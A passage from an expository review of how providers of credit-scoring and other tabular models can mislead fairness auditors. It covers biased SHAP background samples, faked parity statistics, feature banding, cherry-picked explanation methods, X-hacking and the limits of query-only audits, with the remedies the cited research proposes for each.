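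For privacy reasons, the company hands over the full records of only a few hundred people. This wouldn't look suspicious, because SHAP is slow on large samples, and some standard SHAP tools automatically cut a larger background dataset down to 100 people.

This background sample contains only men, so the company can't hide the effect of gender by changing the share of men. If the model were linear, gender would get the same attribution whichever men the company chose. The trick requires a model in which gender matters more for some people than for others.

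Suppose the lender approves men who earn at least £30,000 and women who earn at least £50,000. Men and women have the same income distribution: 40% earn less than £30,000, 20% earn between £30,000 and £50,000, and 40% earn more. The lender therefore approves 60% of men and 40% of women. With an honest sample, SHAP correctly attributes −0.20 to gender and 0 to income.

Now the lender replaces the middle-income men in the sample with high-income men. The model approves both groups, so the sample's approval rate stays at 60%. Half of gender's attribution comes from switching gender at the man's income, and half from switching it at the woman's income. Switching gender no longer changes the decision at any of the men's incomes, so the first half disappears. SHAP now attributes −0.10 to gender and −0.10 to income, and half of the discrimination looks like an effect of income.

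### How the company chooses the sample

Laberge and colleagues' algorithm gives each man a probability of entering the sample. If gender's honest attribution is negative, it chooses the probabilities that minimise

−Σ ωⱼ · φⱼ + λ · W

The symbols have these meanings:

- ωⱼ is the probability of drawing man j.
- φⱼ is gender's average attribution when SHAP compares the women with man j alone.
- W is the Wasserstein distance between the model's outputs under biased and honest sampling. It measures how far the outputs would have to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other.
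- λ determines how much the company cares about resembling the full data.

The company tries many values of λ. For each one, it draws 100 samples and runs the auditor's tests on them. Among the probabilities whose samples fail the tests less than 10% of the time, it uses those that give gender the smallest attribution. It does not manipulate how it draws the women.

The auditor runs two tests on each group. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest difference between the cumulative distributions of outputs in the company's sample and in a random sample from the full data. A Wald test checks whether the average output in the company's sample is too far from the average for the whole group. Together, the tests wrongly flagged honest companies 3.8% to 5.0% of the time.

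Laberge and colleagues carried out 46 attacks on neural networks, random forests and boosted trees, using samples of 200 people. The sensitive attribute's attribution typically fell by about 90% on COMPAS and Bank Marketing, and by about 50% on Adult Income and Communities and Crime. In one example from Adult Income, gender had the most negative attribution before the attack and ranked sixth afterwards. The tests consistently failed to detect the manipulation. Drawing many random samples and keeping the one that made the model look fairest was less effective, because such samples rarely differ enough from the full data.

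The auditor in these experiments was at a serious disadvantage because the tests covered only the model's outputs, which the algorithm deliberately kept close to the originals. In the lender example, an auditor who knew the real distribution of men's incomes would notice that nobody in the sample earned between £30,000 and £50,000. The attack targets ordinary SHAP, not the version that uses conditional sampling, and the main experiments hid only one sensitive attribute at a time.

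### Faking the gap itself

The idea comes from *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara, 2019), which used it to fake fairness statistics instead of explanations. In the paper's scenario, a company publishes a sample of its decisions so that outsiders can calculate the parity gap. The company could set quotas that give men and women equal approval rates in the sample and fill them at random, but this might visibly distort other features, such as income. The proposed algorithm meets the same quotas while keeping the distribution of features as close as possible to the original.

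One simulation used a lender whose applicants had incomes spread evenly between 0 and 1. The lender approved men with incomes above 0.3 and women with incomes above 0.5, which produced a gap of 0.20 between their approval rates. From 1,000 applicants, the algorithm picked a sample of 200 with an approval rate of about 60% in each group, which reduced the gap to below 0.10. A detector that had the incomes and genders of 200 other applicants flagged this sample about 5% of the time, no more often than it would flag an honestly drawn one.

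The small samples help explain this. To lower the men's approval rate from 70% to 60%, the company has to raise the share of men with incomes below 0.3 from 30% to 40%. With about 100 men in each dataset, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test flags only differences of more than about 19 percentage points. With 1,000 men in each, the threshold would fall to about 6 points, and the test would probably detect the change.

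Fukuchi and colleagues got similar results on COMPAS and Adult Income with samples of 2,000 people. But their detector didn't have the decisions about the people in its own reference data, so it couldn't check whether the company's approval rates were realistic.

### Tests with access to the full data

Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues (2025) gave the detector much more information in *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*. A company submits a sample to an auditor, who calculates the disparate impact ratio by dividing the lower group approval rate by the higher one. Regulators often require at least 0.80. The lender with approval rates of 40% and 60% has a ratio of 0.67 and would fail, but a sample with rates of 45% and 55% would pass with 0.82. A supervisory authority can then compare the sample with the company's full data, including the decisions.

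The authority uses seven tests based on four measures of the difference between two distributions: the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the Wasserstein distance, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic and the maximum mean discrepancy. Some tests compare only gender and decisions, while others include all the features. The authority rejects the sample if it fails any test.

The researchers simulated several ways to cheat, and those that changed people's features were easy to detect at both sample sizes they tried, 10% and 20% of the full data. The Kullback–Leibler tests were especially effective against altered records because the Kullback–Leibler divergence becomes infinite if the sample contains a combination of values that never occurs in the full data. The Wasserstein distance can stay small in that case, since an altered record may still be close to a real one.

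The most successful methods gave some real people more weight or replaced records with copies of other real records. The table shows the highest ratio that any method achieved while passing all seven tests. The full Adult Income dataset contained 5,000 people, and each of the others contained 20,000.

| Dataset | True ratio | Best undetected ratio, 10% sample | Best undetected ratio, 20% sample |
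|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Employment | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Public health coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | No improvement |
| Bank account fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Residential mobility | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Income | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Travel time to work | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Larger samples left less room for cheating on every dataset, but doubling the sample didn't change which companies could pass. On three datasets, a dishonest company could reach 0.80 with either sample size. In two of these, the true ratio was fairly close to 0.80. In the third, the fraud data, only about 1% of cases had a positive outcome, so changing very few records was enough. The tests are therefore better at stopping a company from hiding severe discrimination than from faking a pass when it narrowly misses the threshold.

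These figures assume that the company knows the tests and can draw 100 samples in search of one that passes. Lafargue and colleagues also tried Fukuchi and colleagues' method on Adult Income. Only 5 of 10,000 samples passed all seven tests, and the highest ratio among those five was 0.47. The method is much easier to detect when the authority knows the decisions, although it wasn't designed to balance fairness against these tests.

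As with FRAUD-Detect, an authority with this much data can measure the unfairness directly, so the tests are more useful as evidence that the company submitted a misleading sample.

### Putting age into bands

The way a provider records a feature can also change its attribution, even if the provider doesn't intend to deceive anyone. Companies often group ages into bands, for example. Suppose a linear model adds 0.01 to the score for each year of age, and the average age in the background sample is 41. A 22-year-old's age gets an attribution of 0.01 · (22 − 41) = −0.19. Now suppose the provider records everyone under 50 as 35, the average age in that band, and everyone else as 65. If 80% of the sample is under 50, the average is still 41, but the 22-year-old's attribution shrinks to 0.01 · (35 − 41) = −0.06.

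Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, studied this with US census data. Age was the most important feature in one person's income prediction. When the researchers divided age into 12 bands without changing the model, age fell to fifth place and its attribution dropped from 0.99 to 0.37.

They also retrained the model with ages grouped into bands, as a company might do for ordinary reasons. Age's rank then changed by as many as 20 places for some people. Where age had ranked first, it often fell three to five places.

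A company can also choose the age bands deliberately. Hwang and colleagues used a search algorithm to find the boundaries that made age look least important, while the attributions still added up to the original decision for at least 88% of people. In data on public health insurance, merging the white and Black categories reduced race's importance almost to zero.

In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) found smaller effects in a more controlled experiment. Patel trained a random forest on the Adult Income dataset, kept it fixed, and explained its predictions for 120 people with age grouped into 3, 5 or 10 bands. Age's SHAP attribution typically changed by 2.4 to 59 times the random variation between two runs of SHAP.

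The figure of 59 is large because SHAP's random variation was tiny. The change itself was only about 2 percentage points of predicted probability. The overall ranking of features hardly changed, and the three most important features typically stayed the same. With LIME, the change exceeded the random variation in only two of the six set-ups.

Hwang and colleagues' largest shifts are therefore a poor guide to how banding affects a typical person. They are more relevant to a company that can choose the coding, since it can look for one of the unusual cases. An auditor who reads only the top three features would often miss the effect of banding, but one who compares the sizes of attributions could reach a different conclusion about how much age mattered.

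Patel also proved that, for Kernel SHAP, putting ages into bands is equivalent to explaining the original model's prediction for a person with a rounded age, using a background sample with rounded ages. Recoding is therefore another way to change the data behind the explanation. It can also change the prediction, though in Patel's experiment the predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people.

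### Letting the auditor draw the data

The obvious remedy is to let the auditor choose the sample. Lafargue and colleagues recommend this, along with access to the full dataset where possible and the right to request more data. Privacy concerns need not prevent the auditor from choosing the sample. The lender could give the auditor a numbered list of all applicants without their details, and the auditor could pick numbers at random and request only those records.

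The list must be complete, however, because even a random sample is misleading if the lender has left out some of the women it refused. The auditor would need independent information to check the list, such as the names of people known to have applied. Fukuchi and colleagues likewise concluded that society needs a way to certify the results companies report.

The sample must also be large enough. If the true approval rate for men is 60%, a random sample of 100 men will usually give a figure within about 10 percentage points of it, and a sample of 1,000 within about 3.

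The auditor must decide in advance who belongs in an explanation's background sample. Random sampling doesn't settle this, since a random sample of women would still give gender an attribution of zero in the lender's linear model. To see how gender affects women's scores, the auditor needs to compare women with men. The auditor should also ask for both the original features, such as exact ages, and the coded versions, and check whether the explanation depends on the coding. Hwang and colleagues recommend that audits cover such data-engineering decisions.

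Finally, the auditor needs to query the model directly instead of relying on outputs the provider reports. *The Unseen Hand* (Khan and Khan, 2026) shows that reassigning a model's scores among people after the model has run can reduce the protected feature's SHAP attribution to almost zero. The provider also shouldn't learn in advance which people the auditor will select, or it could prepare a model that treats those people fairly.

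## Choosing among explanation methods that disagree

A lender can choose which explanation method to report without changing its model, data or decisions. Different methods often give different explanations of the same decision. Krishna, Han and colleagues call this the disagreement problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022).

### How much the methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues first asked 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies what they would count as a disagreement. All but one said that the raw numbers from different methods aren't comparable. They look instead at which features come top, in what order, and whether each feature counts for or against the person. The researchers turned these answers into six measures. Four of them compare the k most important features in two explanations:

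- **Feature agreement** is the share of the k features that appear in both lists.
- **Rank agreement** counts only shared features that have the same position.
- **Sign agreement** counts only shared features that push the decision in the same direction.
- **Signed rank agreement** requires the same position and the same direction.

The other two measures compare how the explanations order any set of features the user selects. One is rank correlation, and the other is the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

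Suppose LIME and SHAP give these top three features for a woman whom the lender refused, where a minus sign means that the feature counted against her:

| Position | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gender (−) | Debt (−) |
| 2 | Income (−) | Income (+) |
| 3 | Debt (−) | Postcode (−) |

Feature agreement is 2/3, rank agreement and sign agreement are both 1/3, and signed rank agreement is zero. But an auditor would care most that gender is missing from SHAP's list, and the scores don't show this. Two lists of ten features could have a feature agreement of 0.9 and differ only in whether they include gender.

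The researchers applied these measures to LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods, using eight predictive models and four datasets: COMPAS, German Credit, news articles and photographs. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated feature rankings for several defendants. Feature agreement looked better, but the researchers compared the top five of only seven features. Any two such lists must share at least three features, and random lists would score 0.71 on average.

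Disagreement was stronger on German Credit, which has 20 features, and stronger still on the news articles, where rank agreement was mostly below 0.1. However, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 on photographs divided into large regions, and some pairs of gradient methods agreed consistently.

Of the 25 data scientists, 21 (84%) said they had often run into disagreements between explanations at work. In a separate study, the researchers showed 25 academics and practitioners pairs of explanations of the COMPAS network. When Kernel SHAP and another method disagreed, participants chose Kernel SHAP 66.7% of the time. Some gave reasons unrelated to the case, such as a method's theory or how recently it was published. One participant noticed that a gradient method gave weight only to age and race, and took this as a possible sign of biased data.

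Of the fourteen participants who had met disagreements between methods in their own work, seven relied on a personal rule, such as picking a favourite method, and five had no way to resolve the conflict. The paper reports these twelve as the 86% who used an arbitrary rule or none. The sample is tiny, but a lender that picked a method for its own reasons would evidently not be breaking any established professional practice.

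### A model that uses only postcode

Two explanation methods can disagree without either being wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that a gradient and a SHAP value are different quantities, so we should expect them to differ. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreements to how a method divides the effect of features that act together and whether it accounts for correlations between features. A lender can exploit the choice about correlations to remove race from an explanation without reporting a false number.

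Suppose half of a lender's applicants are Black and half are white. One postcode area is home to 80% of the Black applicants and 20% of the white ones. The lender's model rejects everyone who lives there and approves everyone else, so the parity gap is 0.60. Race is not an input to the model, but the auditor includes it among the features to explain.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, compare the two standard ways to calculate Shapley values. The interventional variant is ordinary SHAP, and the observational variant uses conditional sampling, which takes correlations between features into account. They give these attributions:

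| Applicant | Decision | Race, interventional | Race, observational | Postcode, interventional | Postcode, observational |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, inside the area | Refused | 0 | −0.15 | −0.50 | −0.35 |
| Black, outside the area | Approved | 0 | −0.15 | +0.50 | +0.65 |
| White, inside the area | Refused | 0 | +0.15 | −0.50 | −0.65 |

In the observational calculation, learning only that an applicant is Black lowers the expected chance of approval from 0.50 to 0.20. Learning this when the postcode is already known does not change the expected chance. The average of these two changes, −0.30 and 0, is −0.15.

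Chen and colleagues defend both variants. In one experiment, they trained a model to predict defaults on a lending platform and replaced each applicant's most important features with average values. The predicted risk fell much further when they used the interventional variant to pick the features, because the observational variant credits features that the model doesn't use. They conclude that the interventional variant is better for explaining a bank's refusals, and for most other purposes.

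The observational variant was better for learning about the world. The researchers simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the observational variant recovered more of the 40. They also trained a model to predict deaths without giving it people's body mass index. The observational variant still gave body mass index some importance, and the researchers suggest using this property to find models that depend implicitly on an excluded sensitive feature.

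The lender and an auditor who accuses it could therefore both cite *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020). The lender could argue that the observational variant assigns importance to a feature that isn't an input to the model, and the auditor could reply that the interventional variant relies on the model's outputs for unrealistic inputs.

Both variants are correct, but they measure different things. The zero means that changing an applicant's recorded race would not change the decision. The −0.15 reflects the lower approval rate of Black applicants, and with two groups of equal size it is always a quarter of the parity gap in a model like this one. Even the Black applicant whom the lender approved gets the same −0.15. The observational figure therefore adds little for an auditor who has already measured the gap, but an auditor who sees only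 the zero could easily conclude that there is no gap.

### Whether one explanation is the right one

Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model generally has no "true internal reason" for a decision. An explanation method can describe only geometric properties of the model and its data, such as how steeply the score changes near the applicant or how far away the nearest approval lies. Each method highlights some of these properties, and nothing in the model makes one choice correct. They compare choosing a method to clustering unlabelled data, where tests can rule out absurd results but can't identify a single correct one. When interests conflict, the provider can highlight whichever property suits it.

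They identify four choices that give the provider this freedom, and illustrate each of them:

- **The method.** Four methods gave markedly different explanations of one person's prediction on Adult Income.
- **The settings.** LIME's results depend on the number of altered copies and on how quickly their weight falls with distance. Counterfactuals depend on how the method measures distance.
- **The model.** On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, yet their SHAP values could differ even for people who received the same prediction from both.
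- **The reference data.** Changing the background sample can move almost all of an attribution from one feature to another.

Counterfactuals leave the explainer especially wide discretion. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person when they examined a common type of black-box model trained on the German Credit dataset. For a typical applicant, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another model that had made the same decision.

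These examples show that the freedom exists, but most of them concern individuals in small public datasets, so they don't measure how much freedom a particular lender has. The philosophical claim also doesn't apply to questions that are precise enough to have a right answer. In the postcode example, the interventional attribution of race is exactly zero. But an applicant who asks "Why was I refused?" isn't asking a question that precise, and the provider can decide what it means.

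### Who gains from choosing the counterfactual

*Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) describes three ways to exploit the freedom to choose an explanation while keeping every explanation technically correct. A provider can switch methods, change a method's settings, or rerun a randomized method until it produces a convenient explanation. If gender appeared among the top three features in 80% of LIME runs, a lender that ran LIME ten times would have an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of getting at least one list without gender.

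They illustrate the choice of method with a refused applicant from a dataset of Australian credit applications. These are some of the changes that different counterfactual algorithms said would have led to approval:

| Algorithm | Features changed |
|---|---|
| SEDC | Bank account |
| DiCE | Other investments |
| CBR | Time at residence, bank account |
| NICE, favouring few changes | Time at residence, job status, time in employment, savings |
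| NICE, favouring small changes | The same four features and age |
| WIT | All 14 features, including age and sex |

A lender worried about a complaint of age discrimination could report any of the first four. It could even defend its choice as the most helpful, since opening a bank account is easier than changing 14 things. Sex appears in the last row, but this is not evidence of discrimination, because the algorithm changed everything else at the same time.

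Some algorithms also let the provider choose which features a counterfactual may change. This is useful for excluding features that applicants can't change, such as age. But if the lender excludes gender, the algorithm will never report that changing gender would have reversed a refusal.

Goethals and colleagues consider that a provider could use explanations to hide discrimination, avoid blame, promote a political view or make money. For example, an employer might tell a rejected candidate to learn Python and show them an advertisement for a course. A lender can choose among counterfactuals that lead to different interest rates. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, warn more generally that such explanations give decision makers unchecked power.

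The choice of explanation can even create discrimination that the model doesn't contain. Suppose a lender tells refused men to borrow slightly less and refused women with the same finances to earn much more. Both explanations may be true, but more of the men will succeed when they reapply. An audit of the model alone would miss this, so the auditor would have to compare the explanations each group received. Goethals and colleagues present these as scenarios, not documented cases.

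### X-hacking: choosing the model for its explanation

A provider that has chosen one explanation method can still search for a model for which that method produces a favourable explanation. *X-Hacking* (Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) names this practice after p-hacking, in which researchers try many analyses and report only those with a statistically significant result. Every model in the search can be one that a data scientist might have built in good faith.

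They tested the idea on 23 datasets. For each, they trained a random forest with default settings as a baseline and used SHAP to identify its most important feature. They then ran software that automatically tries different model types and ways of preparing the data, to find a model at least as accurate as the baseline in which that feature was no longer among the top three.

An hour of ordinary searching found no such model for about a third of the datasets. For a similar share, almost every model that beat the baseline had different top features. The researchers then built a search for models with both high accuracy and a low SHAP value. Within an hour, it found a suitable model for 15 of the 23 datasets. Fourteen of these took under six minutes each, and German Credit took 55.

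X-hacking can also reverse the apparent direction of an effect. In heart disease data, height looked protective in several models that were more accurate than the baseline, but not in the baseline.

The experiments targeted whichever feature ranked first, sensitive or not, and a default random forest is a fairly weak baseline. A feature that drops to fourth place may also still matter a great deal. But the researchers' simulations suggest that sensitive attributes would often be good targets. A search could shift attribution away from a feature without losing accuracy if other features contained the same information, but not if all the features were independent. Ceccon and colleagues found that gender in Adult Income is highly predictable from the other features.

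X-hacking differs from the other tricks in this section because it changes the model, and the new explanation may describe the new model correctly. A conscientious lender would also search among equally accurate models to find a fairer one. The auditor can distinguish X-hacking from this kind of search by comparing the old and new models' outcomes. If gender's attribution falls from first place to tenth and the parity gap falls from 0.20 to 0.05, women have benefited. If the gap stays at 0.20, the new model has probably replaced gender with proxies.

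Sharma and colleagues suggest that a reviewer with the data could train many plausible models and plot the feature's attribution in each. A reported value far in the tail would be consistent with X-hacking but wouldn't prove it. The reviewer's models may not be representative, and the value would also fall in the tail if the lender had deliberately stopped using gender. The researchers have no evidence that anyone has used X-hacking in practice.

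### Reporting several methods, or making them agree

One response is to require several explanations and treat the differences between them as information, as *XALIGN* (2026) recommends. This works well in the postcode example, where one variant gives race an attribution of zero and the other gives −0.15. From the two together, the auditor can infer that the model doesn't use race directly but that its decisions still correlate with race.

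The auditor has to know what each method calculates to read the results this way. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes checking that the methods explain the same output and the same features, and then comparing how they fill in absent features. The provider must also not choose the methods, since it could submit three that all overlook gender. GRANITE tries to reduce disagreement by dividing the data into regions where interactions or correlations matter less, but an explanation could show little about gender within a region where nearly everyone is a woman.

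In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) instead train the model so that its explanations agree. They add a term to the training loss that penalises differences between the explanations from two gradient methods. On a housing dataset, the share of feature pairs that these two methods put in the same order rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement also rose from 56% to 79% between LIME and SmoothGrad, which the training hadn't compared. On an electricity-price dataset, the improvement lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points.

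The researchers acknowledge that consensus alone doesn't make a model more interpretable. It would also be a poor test for fairwashing, because methods can agree on a misleading answer. When Dimanov and colleagues retrained a network to hide gender, all six explanation methods they tried gave gender a lower average rank than before.

### Scoring the explanations

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that common scores for how faithful an explanation is to the model can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of these scores are sufficiency, which measures how much of the model's output remains when only the features named in the explanation are present, and comprehensiveness, which measures how much the output drops when those features are removed. Such disagreement can give a provider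 an excuse for reporting a less faithful explanation.

Suppose a model gives an applicant a 0.90 probability of refusal. One explanation names race and the other names income, and the auditor tests both:

| Named feature | Output with only this feature | Output without this feature | Loss when only this feature remains | Drop when this feature is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
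| Income | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Race scores higher on sufficiency because race alone preserves more of the output, but income scores higher on comprehensiveness because postcode supplies most of the information lost when race is removed. A lender that wanted to report income could truthfully say that it had chosen the more faithful explanation by a standard measure.

Some scores also favour particular methods. Rawal and colleagues note that when a score is based on altering the important features, the evaluator can choose alterations that make it repeat LIME's or SHAP's own calculation, which gives that method a perfect score. Their alternative, AXE, doesn't alter inputs, but someone must still decide how many features and neighbours to use.

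Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement, and that the evaluator must use the explanation's purpose to justify how they fill in the missing details. They apply this to a US bank's proposed procedure for choosing the reasons it gives refused applicants. The setting supports some of the procedure's choices but doesn't clearly justify others. A score can therefore help once the parties have agreed on the explanation's purpose, but it can't determine that purpose.

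### Fixing the method in advance

The most direct remedy is to choose the explanation method and its settings before anyone sees the results. Goethals and colleagues want governments to decide which method applies in which situation and to give the people affected a say. Until then, they would require providers to disclose the method and settings they used.

Disclosure after the fact is much weaker, as an example from Hinns and colleagues shows. A 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000 is refused a loan. Two of the available counterfactuals are:

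- earn €28,000 and be a man
- earn €26,000, have a permanent job and be 31

If the lender prefers fewer changes, it should report the counterfactual that mentions gender. If it prefers the smallest total distance, with each feature on a common scale, it should report the one without gender, which has a distance of 1.025 rather than 1.044. The lender can look at both, report the one without gender and then announce that it always minimises distance. Hinns and colleagues define cherry-picking as reporting an explanation that isn't the best by the provider's real criterion, but an auditor sees only the stated criterion.

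They found that even an auditor with full access to the procedure would struggle to detect cherry-picking. Ordinary variation between acceptable settings often affected the quality of counterfactuals more than cherry-picking did. A complete specification would therefore have to cover the model, data, search method, ranking criterion, tie-breaking rule and, if the method involves chance, the random seed.

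Fixing all this in advance prevents the provider from picking a favourable explanation afterwards, but it doesn't ensure that the chosen method is good. A regulator that required interventional SHAP would always clear the postcode lender of using race. The regulator would also have to limit the search for models, and Sharma and colleagues think a plan registered in advance would work only if it covered the full range of models and settings that automated software can try.

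If an auditor announces the method early, a dishonest provider also learns which explainer to fool. The auditor could reduce this risk by publishing a short list of acceptable methods, each with fixed settings, and drawing one at random after the provider has handed over the model. Slack and colleagues' classifiers that fooled LIME didn't fool SHAP, so a provider would have to prepare for every method on the list. The random draw would not protect against a model like the postcode lender's if every listed method ignored correlations.

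## What an auditor with query access alone can prove

An auditor who can only query a model has to rely on the decisions, and sometimes the explanations, that the provider's server returns. The provider can invent the explanations, give the auditor different answers than it gives customers, or change the model after the audit.

### One explanation from a remote service

*The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares a service that hides discrimination behind a false explanation to a bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but tells a rejected guest that the club doesn't allow white shoes. The guest can see that their own shoes are white, but not whether the bouncer turns away everyone in white shoes, as the explanation implies.

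Le Merrer and Trédan prove that a single explanation can never rule out discrimination, even if it always fits the applicant and the decision. The provider can cheat in three steps:

1. It runs its discriminatory model on the applicant and records the decision.
2. It builds a second model that ignores the sensitive attribute but makes the same decision about this applicant.
3. It sends the applicant the first model's decision with an explanation of the second model.

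A suitable second model always exists because it has to match only one decision. It is also easy to find, because half of all possible models that ignore gender are suitable. Each of these models has an opposite that reverses all its answers, and exactly one of the two matches the decision.

With a decision tree, the provider only has to cut out the question about gender. Suppose a lender approves men who earn at least £30,000 and women who earn at least £50,000, so it refuses a woman who earns £40,000. If the lender removes the gender question and keeps the branch that she followed, the remaining tree refuses anyone who earns less than £50,000, which fits her case. For a man with the same income, the same procedure produces a tree that approves anyone who earns at least £30,000.

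### Comparing several people's explanations

The woman and the man could expose the lender by comparing what it told them, because his approval contradicts her explanation. Le Merrer and Trédan call two applicants an incoherent pair if they differ only in sensitive attributes but receive different decisions. A model has such a pair if and only if it uses those attributes, so finding one pair proves that it does, provided that its decisions don't vary at random. Proving that no pair exists would require testing every possible applicant. Like the swap test for text models, this comparison misses discrimination through proxies.

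To see how many comparisons an auditor might need, the researchers trained 30 neural networks on German Credit. They assumed the provider would want to hide four features: employment, age, foreign status, and a combined feature for sex and marital status. They took 50 real applicants and gave each one the hidden features of the other 49 in turn. Replacing all four features changed 4.25% of the decisions, while replacing only sex and marital status changed 0.27%.

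If a share p of pairs is incoherent, the chance of finding at least one in k random pairs is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A 99% chance therefore requires 107 pairs when the auditor changes all four features, and about 1,700 when the auditor changes only sex and marital status. (The paper gives 160 and 2,555, which would actually provide 99.9% confidence.)

These numbers are large mainly because the networks rarely used the hidden features. If 20% of the lender's applicants earn between £30,000 and £50,000, switching an applicant's gender changes one decision in five, and 21 pairs are enough. But real complainants seldom have a counterpart who differs only in gender, and a provider can block users who submit many invented applications. An explanation that states a general rule is easier to refute, because any approved applicant who earns less than £50,000 contradicts what the lender told the woman.

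### A model that changes after the audit

Even if the provider answers every query honestly, it can deploy another model the next day. The auditor could repeat the old queries, but the provider can choose a new model that answers them the same way. Unless the provider has published a cryptographic commitment that fixes the model, the auditor can't rule out any model consistent with the recorded answers.

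Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, define an audit that would survive such a change. They call it manipulation-proof if

|μ(h) − μ̂| ≤ ε for every model h that the provider could switch to

Here μ̂ is the auditor's estimate of the parity gap, μ(h) is the new model's gap, and ε is the error the auditor will tolerate. The provider can switch to any model that gives the same answers to the audited queries and is of the type it has declared, such as a linear model.

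An accurate estimate isn't necessarily manipulation-proof. In Yan and Zhang's example, the model gives everyone in one group the same unfavourable answer, and the auditor queries a random half of the other group. The auditor can estimate the gap between the groups well, but the provider can later change its answers about the unqueried half and move the gap by up to 0.50.

Knowing the type of model can solve this problem. Suppose a lender declares that it approves everyone above some income threshold. The auditor sorts 1,000 applicants by income and asks about the one in the middle. If the lender approves that person, the threshold is lower, and the auditor next asks about the middle of the lower half. Ten queries are enough to determine all 1,000 decisions. The lender can't change any of them without contradicting an earlier answer or abandoning its declared type of model.

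Yan and Zhang generalise this idea with an algorithm that always picks the query with the best worst-case outcome. No deterministic method can guarantee the same accuracy with fewer queries, but finding that query is computationally intractable. They also designed a more practical randomised version. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* that this version still requires the auditor to train many copies of the model.

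### Why clever queries stop helping

The income example works because one answer reveals many others. Godinot and colleagues show what happens when a model is flexible enough to produce any pattern of decisions. An answer about one applicant then reveals nothing about the rest, and the gaps that remain possible after the audit span a range of

2 − (share of men audited + share of women audited)

The gap here ranges from 1, if the lender approves all men and no women, to −1, if it approves all women and no men. The formula depends on how many men and women the auditor checks but not on which ones, so no strategy for choosing queries can do better than random sampling.

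A lender has 500 male and 500 female applicants and approves 300 of the men and 250 of the women, a gap of 0.10 in approval rates. The auditor checks 100 men and 100 women at random and finds 60 and 50 approvals. The lender can then approve all the other men and refuse all the other women, which brings the totals to 460 men and 50 women and the gap to 0.82. If it did the reverse, the gap would be −0.78. The range is 1.60, as the formula predicts.

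No real model is completely flexible, so Godinot and colleagues also studied models with limited capacity. In one simulation with 1,000 possible inputs, the model could memorise only 500 answers and the auditor could check 300. Even the best choice of queries only just reduced the range to 1.

The researchers then tested linear models, perceptrons, decision trees and boosted trees on three real datasets, with the auditor checking 10% of each. On Adult Income and a dataset of student grades, the most flexible models left almost the widest possible range. Linear models left a very narrow range on the larger datasets, but on the student data, with only 395 records, they could also fit many patterns. An auditor who learns that a lender uses a simple linear model can therefore prove much more than one auditing a large boosted-tree model. The researchers hope their results will persuade legislators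 to give regulators more than query access.

### How far the gap can grow

Verma and colleagues calculate how much a provider could widen the gap after an audit. At the lender above, the provider can do this by approving the 200 refused men and refusing the 250 approved women. There are N = 450 such people, and each changed decision adds 1/500 to the gap. If the auditor checks B people, at least N − B of these decisions remain open to change. The gap can therefore grow by at least

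(N − B) / s_max

where s_max is the size of the larger group. The bound is exact when the groups are equally large. An audit of 200 people leaves room for an increase of (450 − 200)/500 = 0.50, so the gap could rise from 0.10 to 0.60.

This figure assumes that all 200 people audited are either men who were refused or women who were approved. The auditor could ensure this only by knowing the decisions in advance. A random sample of 200 would contain about 90 such people. The table compares the two cases.

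| People audited | Highest possible gap, best selection | Highest possible gap, typical random sample |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| 400 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| 800 | 0.10 | 0.28 |

The best selection is consistent with Godinot and colleagues' result. If the auditor checks 100 refused men and 100 approved women, the gap can't exceed 0.60, but it could be as low as −1, because the lender could still refuse every man and approve every woman. The range is again 1.60 wide, although the auditor may care only about one end of it.

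Such a lopsided sample would also be useless for measuring the original gap, so Verma and colleagues derive a second bound for auditors whose sample must reflect the true gap. This bound leaves the provider more room to widen the gap. At the lender, any sample of 100 men and 100 women that correctly shows a 10-point gap in favor of men contains exactly 90 refused men and approved women in total. The gap could then rise to 0.82, as with a random sample.

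The bound depends mainly on the assumption that the provider can freely change every unaudited decision. To do so, the provider would need a model that can fit any set of answers and would have to disregard the cost. A lender that widened its gap to 0.82 would approve every unaudited man, however unlikely he was to repay, and reject many creditworthy women. The calculation also covers a fixed list of people, whereas a real lender keeps receiving new applicants.

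When Verma and colleagues restricted the provider to logistic regression or a small neural network, the gap grew much less than the bound allows. On COMPAS, a provider using logistic regression could hardly widen the gap once the auditor had checked more than about 50 people. So although the bound is a good reason not to treat a passed audit as a guarantee, it does not predict well what a lender would do.

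### Catching a provider that lies during the audit

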